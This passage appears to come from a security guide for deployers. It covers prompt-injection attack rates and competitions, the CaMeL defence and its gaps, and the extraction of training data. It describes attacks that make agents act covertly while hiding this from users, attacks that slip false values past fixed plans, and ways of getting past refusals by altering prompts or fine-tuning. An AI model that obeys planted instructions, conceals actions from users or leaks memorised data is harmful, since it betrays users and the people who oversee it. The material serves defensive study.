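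Averages can hide these differences in severity. CAISI examined five injection tasks with an average success rate of 57%. They included sending a harmless e-mail to an untrusted recipient, and e-mailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending the user a ransom demand. Running a malicious script had a high success rate and could enable many further attacks. Large-scale data theft had a low success rate, but CAISI warns against dismissing it, since a single success would do so much damage.

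### What repeated attempts do to the rate

AgentDojo normally runs each attack once. But language models' output is usually partly random, so an attack that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. When CAISI tried the attacks for its five tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

The formula used earlier for an e-mail filter also gives a first estimate of this effect. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability q, and therefore fails with probability 1 − q. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not change the chances of the next, the probability that all n of them fail is (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. In every other case the attacker succeeds at least once, so the probability of at least one success is

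1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

With q = 1% and n = 100, 0.99<sup>100</sup> is about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting through. To keep that chance below 10% over 100 attempts, the deployer would need to reduce the attacker's success rate to about 0.1% per attempt. The attempts can target different people, so an attacker using a method like EchoLeak could send one e-mail to each of a hundred employees.

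The formula overestimates CAISI's own result. At 57% per attempt, at least one of 25 independent attempts would succeed almost every time, but CAISI measured 80%. The main reason is probably that the 57% averages attacks with very different chances of success. If half the attacks always worked and the other half never did, the average success rate would be 50% after one attempt or a thousand.

Later figures show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99% for a hundred, which is much too high.

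An attacker who learns from each failure can also succeed more often than the formula predicts, while a deployer who notices the early attempts can block the sender. Asking for success rates measured at several numbers of attempts is therefore safer than calculating them from a single-attempt rate.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

CAISI tested one model with no added defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) similarly tested 12 published defences, using attacks adapted to each. Its 14 authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ten of the defences were designed wholly or partly to stop prompt injection, and the other two mainly to stop jailbreaks, which the section on Constitutional Classifiers covers. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of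 the time against most of the defences.

The table gives five examples. The rates under fixed attacks for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching come from a test by Nasr and colleagues, while the rate for MetaSecAlign comes from its designers.

| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text is trusted | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
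| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector model | Not given | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | Not given | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test where they could, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand. On a selected set of cases, the participants together succeeded in every case, while one of the automated attacks succeeded in 69%.

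The rates are not estimates of how often a casual attacker would get past these defences. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked a detector, their software could see how confident the detector was. Somebody sending malicious e-mails to a company would learn much less from each failure. Nasr and colleagues reply that security research traditionally assumes a well-resourced attacker who knows the design, because the question is whether a defence works at all. The competition supports their position, since its participants succeeded with only limited feedback. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful, within limits, against unsophisticated attacks.

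Unlike CaMeL, which the next section describes, none of the 12 defences relies on ordinary software to limit what a hijacked agent can do.

### Public competitions

Competitions test current models against new attacks, and one of the largest involved CAISI. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest with a $40,000 prize pool, run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The 41 scenarios covered agents that called tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. CAISI contributed to the method of analysis and would receive data from the contest, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

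In most scenarios, participants had to make the agent take a harmful action without revealing it in its final reply, so that a user who read only the reply would have no reason to suspect anything. In one scenario, the agent marked an e-mail about an urgent contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary.

Participants hijacked every model in at least some attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 0.5% rate understates the risk, because participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. They succeeded in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

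The organisers hid the models' names so that participants could not single out a particular company's model. This makes the results more useful than most for comparing models, although AI developers helped sponsor the contest and several of their employees are among the paper's authors. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages an outside attacker usually lacks. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They also caution against treating the rates as measures of security in real use, partly because participants spread their effort unevenly.

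After the contest, the organisers tried successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the others between 44% and 81% of the time, while attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One group of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who doesn't know which model a deployer uses can therefore develop an attack against a robust model and have a good chance that it will work on the deployed one.

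Unlike Debenedetti and colleagues in 2024, Dziemian and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's general capability and its vulnerability. The model's family and training seemed to matter more.

Gray Swan has held further rounds, and developers now use attacks from its competitions as a standard test. Reflection, a company that publishes its models' weights, lists the arena and a public prompt injection bug bounty among the outside evaluations in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

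### The developers' own figures for 2026

Most current figures come from system cards, the reports developers publish about how a new model was tested. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results for Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic's July 2026 card. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. TechFeed reports that the test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and that Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan, UK AISI and CAISI.

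OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for Astra, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 1,810 attacks in this test also came from Gray Swan's competitions, and OpenAI says it tested Astra with safeguards enabled.

| Model | Attack set | Developer publishing the figure | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
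| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 attacks | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,130 attacks | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 1,130 attacks | Anthropic | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,130 attacks | Anthropic | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 attacks | OpenAI | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks | OpenAI | 8.5% |

Figures can be compared only within the same attack set, and even then with some caution, because a developer chose which results to publish. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in one card and 27.0% in the other, so OpenAI's test may have been harder, or the two companies may have set the model up differently. Scaling Astra's result by the same ratio would give about 6%, still above Opus 5's 2.0%, but the change in difficulty may not be the same for every model.

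The attacks in both sets are also fixed. Gray Swan shared attacks from the competition with the developers whose models it tested. A developer could train on them, and its next model might then perform better on similar attacks than on new ones.

Astra did much better in OpenAI's internal test, resisting 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%. OpenAI generated these attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it also used to train Astra. Astra may be especially good at resisting GPT-Red, so the 8.5% from outside attacks is more useful to a deployer.

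Google uses a different test, described in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, in which the attacker has to extract sensitive information from a conversation without knowing its contents in advance. SecurityWeek reported in 2025 that one adaptive attack in an e-mail scenario succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind (2025) credits additional training on automatically generated injections with making Gemini better at ignoring them. Dziemian and colleagues later measured attack success rates of 16% for Gemini 3 Pro and 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, using attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model. None of these figures covers a Gemini model released in 2026, and none is comparable with those in the table.

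### Questions for a vendor

A vendor's attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. For Opus 4.5, the rate was 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for a hundred. Deployers should ask for the rate at the number of attempts they expect to face. An assistant that reads mail from anybody may face thousands of attempts, while one that reads only files written by staff may face very few.

The vendor should also say whether the attackers could adapt. In Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks, 0.5% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8. VentureBeat reports that when Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool targeted the same model in a coding environment, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded without Anthropic's safeguards and 2.09% with them. The scenarios were different, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap, but a deployer who saw only the 0.5% figure would have underestimated the risk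 in coding.

The tools connected to the model can matter even more. In an article on the Opus 4.6 system card, VentureBeat reported no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. Attacks there succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. A company that plans to let an agent operate desktop software should disregard the coding result.

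The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. If each scenario is treated as one independent trial, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. The result is also for Anthropic's own software, so a deployer that connects Opus 5 to its own browser tool should ask which safeguards come with the model and which belong to Anthropic's product.

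The deployer should also ask how many ordinary tasks the agent completed with the same settings, since a vendor can lower the attack success rate by making the agent refuse more requests.

A deployer can test the exact combination of documents, tools and permissions it will use, which no vendor can do. CAISI's version of AgentDojo and Gray Swan's evaluation kit are both free, although Gray Swan withholds most of the attacks. For the financial assistant from the first section, the user task could be a question about ACME's cash flow and the injection task could be to send out another client's file. The testers should write new attacks, try each one many times, and report file theft separately from less serious failures.

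## CaMeL, a design that limits what injected instructions can do

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design. Unlike the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, CaMeL assumes that planted text will sometimes fool the model, and it uses ordinary software to limit what a fooled model can do. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning". A capability is a tag on a piece of data, recording where the data came from and who may read it.

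### Planning before reading

CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 dual LLM pattern, which divides an agent's work between two models. A privileged model, called the planner here, receives the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never reads the content of any e-mail or document. A quarantined model reads that content and answers narrow questions about it, such as "what is the address in this text?", but has no tools.

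In CaMeL, the planner writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter, which is conventional software and not a model, runs the program line by line. It calls the tools, passes text to the quarantined model and stores each result under a name such as "address". The planner can use that name in its program without receiving the stored value.

Security engineers distinguish between control flow, the actions a program takes and their order, and data flow, the values that pass between those actions. Since the planner finishes the program before anyone opens a document, a sentence in a document cannot add a new action to the program. This protects the control flow but not the data flow, as Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* when he discusses a flaw that the CaMeL paper found in his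 pattern.

### A planted address in the meeting notes

In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The user adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's e-mail address and the document's name. The planner writes a program that finds the notes, extracts the document's name, extracts Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.

If an attacker who can edit the notes adds an instruction to forward the user's whole mailbox, an unprotected agent may follow it. Under the dual LLM pattern this attack fails, because the planner never receives the instruction and the quarantined model cannot send anything. But the attacker can still plant text that makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The planner's program then sends the document to the attacker, even though its code is unchanged.

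CaMeL's tags deal with this second attack. The table shows how the values move through the program, assuming the document is a budget that Bob already has permission to read.

| Step | Result with honest notes | Result with altered notes | What the tags record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the notes | The notes | The notes with planted text | Came from the notes file |
| Extract the document's name | "Budget" | "Budget" | Derived from the notes file |
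| Extract Bob's address | Bob's address | The attacker's address | Derived from the notes file |
| Fetch the document | The budget | The budget | The user and Bob may read it |
| Send the document | Policy check | Policy check | |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these policies as Python functions that check the requested call, its arguments and their tags, then allow or deny the call and give a reason.

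A simple policy for sending e-mail would allow only trusted recipients, such as an address the user typed or had approved earlier. The attacker's address fails this check, so the interpreter refuses to send the document or asks the user. Bob's real address would also fail if he wasn't on the approved list, because it came from the same file. The tags record a value's source, which is not enough to show whether the value is correct.

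Another policy could check whether the recipient is allowed to read the document. The system would then send Bob the budget without asking the user, but would ask before sending it to the attacker. This policy also helps if the attacker keeps Bob's address but changes the document's name to "Salaries", since Bob presumably isn't allowed to read the salary file. But if Bob asked for the budget because he had no access to it, the policy also stops the honest request. The user then has to approve the message and, if somebody has altered the notes, notice that the address isn't Bob's.

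### False content that leaves the plan unchanged

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give an example of an attack that gets past a fixed plan. A user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. An attacker who has put an entry in the calendar can't change the recipient or add a step, but can make the quarantined model write anything in the body of the message. A policy on recipients will not stop this, since the boss is allowed to see the schedule.

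The same applies to an answer on the user's screen, so CaMeL would not prevent the fraud described earlier, in which an assistant gives an employee false bank details for a supplier. If the employee had instead asked the agent to make the payment, a policy could reject any account number taken from an untrusted e-mail, but it would also reject correct numbers from honest senders.

Planted text can also influence which part of a plan the interpreter carries out. Plans often contain conditions, such as "if a cookie notice appears, click to dismiss it". In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent followed its plan and clicked through to a site the attacker chose. They call this branch steering. Policies against it are hard to write because a click, unlike "send e-mail", has no fixed meaning. Foerster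 and colleagues tried cross-checking the screen against the page's code and having another model confirm each result, but found attacks that got past both.

Finally, CaMeL trusts the user's request. If the user copies a paragraph from a malicious website into that request, the planner treats the paragraph as part of its instructions. The CaMeL paper states that prompt injection is not yet solved.

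### Security, completed tasks and cost

The CaMeL paper reports that the system completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the test environment described in the previous section, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The paper's lead author also led the work on AgentDojo, so results from other teams are a useful check. Some of those results are less favourable.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on Claude Haiku 4.5 without any attacks, and it completed 49 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Its policies blocked at least 17 of the others.

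Much of the loss seems to come from the policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on the policies halves the number of AgentDojo banking tasks CaMeL completes. One likely reason is that the tasks include paying a bill found in a file, where the account number comes from an untrusted document, as it would in an attack.

Without policies, CaMeL still protects the control flow. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL. For GPT-4.1, it fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 showed no improvement because it resisted every attack even without CaMeL. These were fixed attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger ones might still work on GPT-5.5. The main argument for CaMeL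 is therefore its design, because the quarantined model has no tools even if an adaptive attacker finds wording that fools it every time.

CaMeL also needs more computation, because it splits the work between two models and the planner has to write a program. *Indirect Prompt Injections*, a 2025 comparison of defences, found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median AgentDojo task, the largest increase of any defence it tested.

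Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. By Nikolaou and colleagues' counts, AgentDojo's four small settings needed 28 policies for tools that change something and rules for tagging the output of 46 read-only tools. A company with hundreds of tools would need many more. Strict policies also mean more requests for approval, and the CaMeL paper warns of user fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start approving everything.

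### Simpler patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They suggest building agents for narrower jobs, on the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any harmful action once an agent has read it. They describe six patterns that apply this principle, and CaMeL is an example of the fifth.

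| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change the content of a call, such as the body of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call handles each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document wrongly classified |
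| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted results only by name | Supply a false value |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a complete program before reading any data | Supply a false value, unless a policy stops it |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes the answer | Influence the answer, if it is in the retrieved data |

For many jobs, a simpler pattern is enough. Suppose a company wants an agent to find this month's invoices among its files and e-mail them to the accounts department. In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model call for each file returns only a yes or no on whether it is an invoice, and the agent then sends the matching files. Instructions in a malicious file can cause that file to be sent to the accounts department, but they can't make the agent open other files or e-mail a stranger. The system doesn't have to track where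 data came from, because a yes-or-no answer can't contain an instruction.

The action selector is even safer, but it sacrifices much of a language model's usefulness. A customer service assistant built this way could direct a customer to the password settings or link to their last order, but it couldn't read the order and explain why it was late.

### Gaps that later researchers found

CaMeL's designers assumed a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues show that its protection can fail when agents pass work to each other. They set up a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL without policies. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to e-mail the applicants' details to an outsider as well. The database agent and the coordinator correctly handled this text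 as data. The coordinator then included the summary in its request to the notification agent, whose planner treats the coordinator's requests as trusted. That planner read the planted instruction and added the e-mail to its program.

Their remedy splits every request between agents into a trusted message, which the receiving planner can read, and a set of named values, which it can't. The interpreter blocks any call whose message contains tool output. With this change, none of the attacks in their benchmark succeeded.

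Garby and colleagues criticise how CaMeL tracks data. Suppose a program first records that a customer is rich, then changes the record only if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the interpreter skips the change and never tags the record as depending on the balance. The unchanged record reveals that the balance is not low, but CaMeL treats it as public and allows it to leave the system. An attacker who controls only a document can't write such a program, so this gap probably matters most when the planner itself has been misled.

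They also point out that CaMeL retries failed runs and that its tracking doesn't cover the software that controls the retries. Whether a policy blocked a run can reveal one small fact about secret data, and enough retries could reveal all of it. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with a machine-checked proof that covers the tracking. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks against this alternative succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs, and its agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does without policies.

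Nikolaou and colleagues address a different limitation. A CaMeL policy examines one tool call at a time, so it is poorly suited to rules about the order of events, such as "get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network". Their extension checks the whole program against such rules before the interpreter runs it, and returns a faulty program to the planner for repair. In a test based on a security team's work, it caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. They had chosen rules that CaMeL could not enforce, so the test shows that the extension works but not how often deployers need it.

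*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system of the same name that drops the fixed plan. Trusted software keeps sensitive data away from the agent and gives it a short summary and a reference number instead. When the agent tries to send something, a separate program checks the exact request against the rules, and only that program can carry it out. In the paper's AgentDojo test with GPT-4o mini, 0.64% of attacks succeeded, compared with 31% against an unprotected agent. The protected agent completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks, nine fewer than the unprotected one.

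### The cost in flexibility

The main objection to CaMeL is that many tasks can't be planned in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The planner can't choose the tools without knowing what the tasks are. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures on ordinary work came from committing to a plan too early. In one common case, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued as normal. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points.

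Foerster and colleagues reply that work is often more predictable than it looks. They tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, which seems very difficult for a planner without access to the screen. Their planner wrote long programs with branches for expected situations, averaging about 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 for AgentDojo. Given five attempts per task, the agent completed 62 of 109 tasks, apparently the ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection. On the first attempt it completed only 31, a rate few deployers would accept for everyday office work.

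Better models reduce the loss. For the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it was 13.4 points instead of 21.6. Another option is to plan one step at a time. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, does this and hides data from the planner only when seeing it would restrict what the agent may do next. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo and completed more tasks than a basic agent under the same policies. Without policy checks, it was still vulnerable to practical attacks.

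Some of the lost flexibility can't be recovered safely. If the entries in a to-do list determine which tools an agent uses, anyone who can add an entry can also direct the agent. Software could accept only the user's entries, but it would need to identify who wrote each one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that an e-mail assistant's choice and order of actions should depend on untrusted data. That seems right for summarising messages or arranging a meeting, but less convincing for an assistant that is supposed to deal with whatever customers ask for by e-mail.

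### What a deployer can adopt

A company that buys a finished assistant can't put an interpreter between the supplier's model and its tools, but it can ask the supplier whether the model that chooses actions also reads retrieved text, whether any software tracks where an address or account number came from, and who writes the rules for sending, sharing and paying. If the product has a setting that requires users to confirm such actions, the company can switch it on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider confirming actions a fairly light burden on a desktop screen and a heavier one with a voice assistant. They add that even a careful user could miss data hidden in an e-mail as invisible characters.

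A deployer that connects a hosted model to its own tools has more options, because CaMeL works without changing the model. *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a 2025 paper on enterprise use, recommends the design to companies that can't retrain a model but need firm control over how it handles untrusted input. The code for CaMeL, FIDES and SecureClaw is public, though it comes from research projects. The deployer would still have to write policies for its own tools.

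A deployer can also put some rules directly into the tools without adopting any of these systems. The financial assistant from the first section could have a sending function that looks up the client's registered address and accepts no other, so a planted address would fail whatever the model had read. This is possible whenever the deployer can list the acceptable values in advance. Blocking network traffic is a weaker substitute, because an agent that is allowed to send e-mail can put confidential data in an ordinary-looking message.

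## Recovering training data from deployed models

A deployed model can reveal text from its training data, and an attacker may need only query access to extract it.

### Why models memorise

A language model learns to predict most text by picking up general patterns of grammar and fact. But no general pattern predicts the digits after "My phone number is", so the model can get better at predicting them only if its weights store something specific to that number. Researchers call this memorisation. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

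Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured which factors increase memorisation. They took passages from The Pile, an 825-gigabyte public text collection used to train the GPT-Neo models, and gave the models the beginning of each passage. A passage counted as memorised if the model produced the next 50 tokens exactly. The largest model had only 6 billion weights, so the study is now dated, but its three main findings still influence the field.

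Larger models memorised more, with a tenfold increase in size raising the share of passages recovered by 19 percentage points. The sample deliberately contained many repeated passages, so the increase with size is more informative than the overall share recovered. To check that larger models weren't simply better at guessing, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

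Models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training data, but the rate rose steadily with the number of copies, up to 900.

Finally, longer prompts extracted more of the training data. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt. Someone who already has most of a document is therefore much more likely to get the rest.

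### What counts as extraction

That experiment measured discoverable memorisation. The tester takes a passage from the training data, gives the model the first part and checks whether it produces the second. The usual version uses 50 tokens for each part and greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The test requires the training data, which an outside attacker seldom has.

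A passage is extractably memorised if an attacker without the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. Extractable memorisation is closer to a real attack but much harder to measure, because nobody can try every prompt.

Both definitions give a yes or no for each passage, but deployed models usually choose tokens partly at random. Suppose a model gives a probability of nearly 100% to every token in a passage except one, which gets 40% while another token gets 60%. Greedy decoding will never produce the passage, but random sampling will produce it about 40% of the time. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed measuring the probability that a passage appears at least once in a given number of queries. The probability for one query is the product of the probabilities of the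 passage's tokens, and the repeated-attempts formula from the section on agent hijacking converts it to the probability for many queries. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, one query produces the whole passage about 0.5% of the time, and an attacker needs about 580 queries to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

Membership inference aims only to determine whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they trained on than to similar new text, so the attacker looks for unusually high probabilities. Membership can be sensitive even if no text leaks. If a debt advice charity trained a model only on its clients' letters, anyone who could show that a particular letter was in the data would know that its writer had sought help with debt.

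### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) attacked GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on an unpublished collection of web pages. They prompted the model with short strings from the internet, then searched Google by hand to see whether its output was already on the web. They confirmed about 600 memorised passages from 40 gigabytes of training data, including some that appeared in only one document.

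The earlier attack had recovered only a small number of training passages, but it was unclear whether the attack was weak or the checking too slow. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that slow checking was the main reason. They ran the same attack on open models with published training data, generated a billion tokens from each and used software to search that data for exact matches. Between 0.16% and 1.44% of the output consisted of passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. They chose 50 tokens because, apart from direct quotations, new news articles never shared a sequence of more than 25 tokens with the older collections.

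The same approach barely worked on ChatGPT, then running gpt-3.5-turbo. Only 0.02% of its output matched known text, because OpenAI had trained it to answer as an assistant instead of continuing the text it received. But when the researchers asked it to repeat a single word over and over, it eventually stopped and produced unrelated text, some of which came from its training data. This attack produced memorised text 150 times as often as ordinary use. The researchers suspect that a long run of one token affects the model much like the marker that separates documents in training, so it starts new text unrelated to the conversation. The attack worked only with words that the software stores as a single token.

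The team spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. OpenAI had not published the training data, so the team checked the output against nine terabytes of text from four public collections. A long, varied passage is extremely unlikely to appear word for word in both by coincidence. This check misses training data that the four collections don't contain. When the team searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 of them, while the collections contained 70.

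Of 15,000 outputs examined, 16.9% contained memorised personal information, such as phone numbers, addresses and birthdays. In one case, ChatGPT produced a real person's e-mail signature with contact details.

The team told OpenAI about the flaw and waited 90 days before publishing. The attack was specific to that model, but the study also exposed a weakness in standard memorisation tests. The researchers used ordinary prompts to give ChatGPT the beginnings of 1,000 passages it had already revealed, and it completed 3.5% of them. A sibling model with less chatbot training completed 75%. A standard test would therefore have rated ChatGPT as very private, although it leaked more than any other model in the study. A deployer that can test only the finished chatbot risks the same error.

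### Whole books from four commercial models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applied the probabilistic measure to books, counting an extraction as successful if its probability reached a set minimum. The same researchers also recovered an entire Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights anyone can download. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues asked whether the safeguards on commercial services would prevent such extraction.

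The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and an instruction to continue it exactly. If the reply was close enough, they repeatedly asked for more without supplying any further text from the book. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and came in the right order. As a control, they tried a novel published after the models' training had ended, and the attack failed on all four models.

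Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the team sent randomly altered versions of the instruction until one worked. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in August and September 2025.

| Model | Altered prompts needed | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
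| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

The table's figures cannot be used to rank the models by how much they memorised, because the researchers tuned the settings separately for each model and reported mainly the best run. They explicitly warn against such comparisons. GPT-4.1's 4.0% reflects its refusal to continue past the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more when they restarted the attack at each chapter and retried after refusals.

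This book was also unusually easy to extract. Most runs on the 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced nearly all of *1984*. All four models are now old, so the results are better evidence about safeguards of this kind than about current products.

### A dispute over fine-tuning and short matches

Fine-tuning is another way around a model's refusals. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, a task that a writing-assistant company might reasonably choose. They then gave the models summaries of other books. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 unrelated authors, in single passages of up to about 460 words. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had a much smaller effect. The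 researchers conclude that fine-tuning on real literature reactivates text the model memorised in its original training.

Liu and colleagues' main claim, that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, is more doubtful. They asked for each passage 100 times, pooled the answers and counted any run of five or more words that matched the book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that five words can match by chance, and that the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The summaries also supplied names, events and some of the original wording, which the model could reassemble into short matches. Cooper also notes that GPT-4o still scored 19.4% on one novel after fine-tuning on machine-written stories, a result that Liu and colleagues treated as close to nothing.

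Cooper also co-wrote the two book studies described above, which use competing measures, but a separate experiment supports his point about length. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages from a model's training data with similar passages written later. When the test required only 10 tokens, the model completed 7.54% of the older passages exactly. The false-positive rate, estimated from the newer passages, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary prediction. At 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

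Cooper also objects that Liu and colleagues did not report how long their matches were, but a version of their paper does. In the tests across authors, matches covered 48.5% of a book on average, but only 5.6% of the matched words were in runs of more than 50 words, which is less than 3% of an average book. Some results were much higher, such as GPT-4o's for *Coraline*, where these runs covered 68.9% of the book. Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine extraction. The evidence therefore supports the warning about fine-tuning but not the claim that models reproduce most books nearly whole.

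An attacker may be unable to extract even text that a model has genuinely memorised. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 queries. Some passages would take about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> attempts. They propose calling a passage extractably memorised only if it passes a comparison with text the model never saw and an attacker could obtain it within a realistic number of queries.

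### Does it matter if the text is already public?

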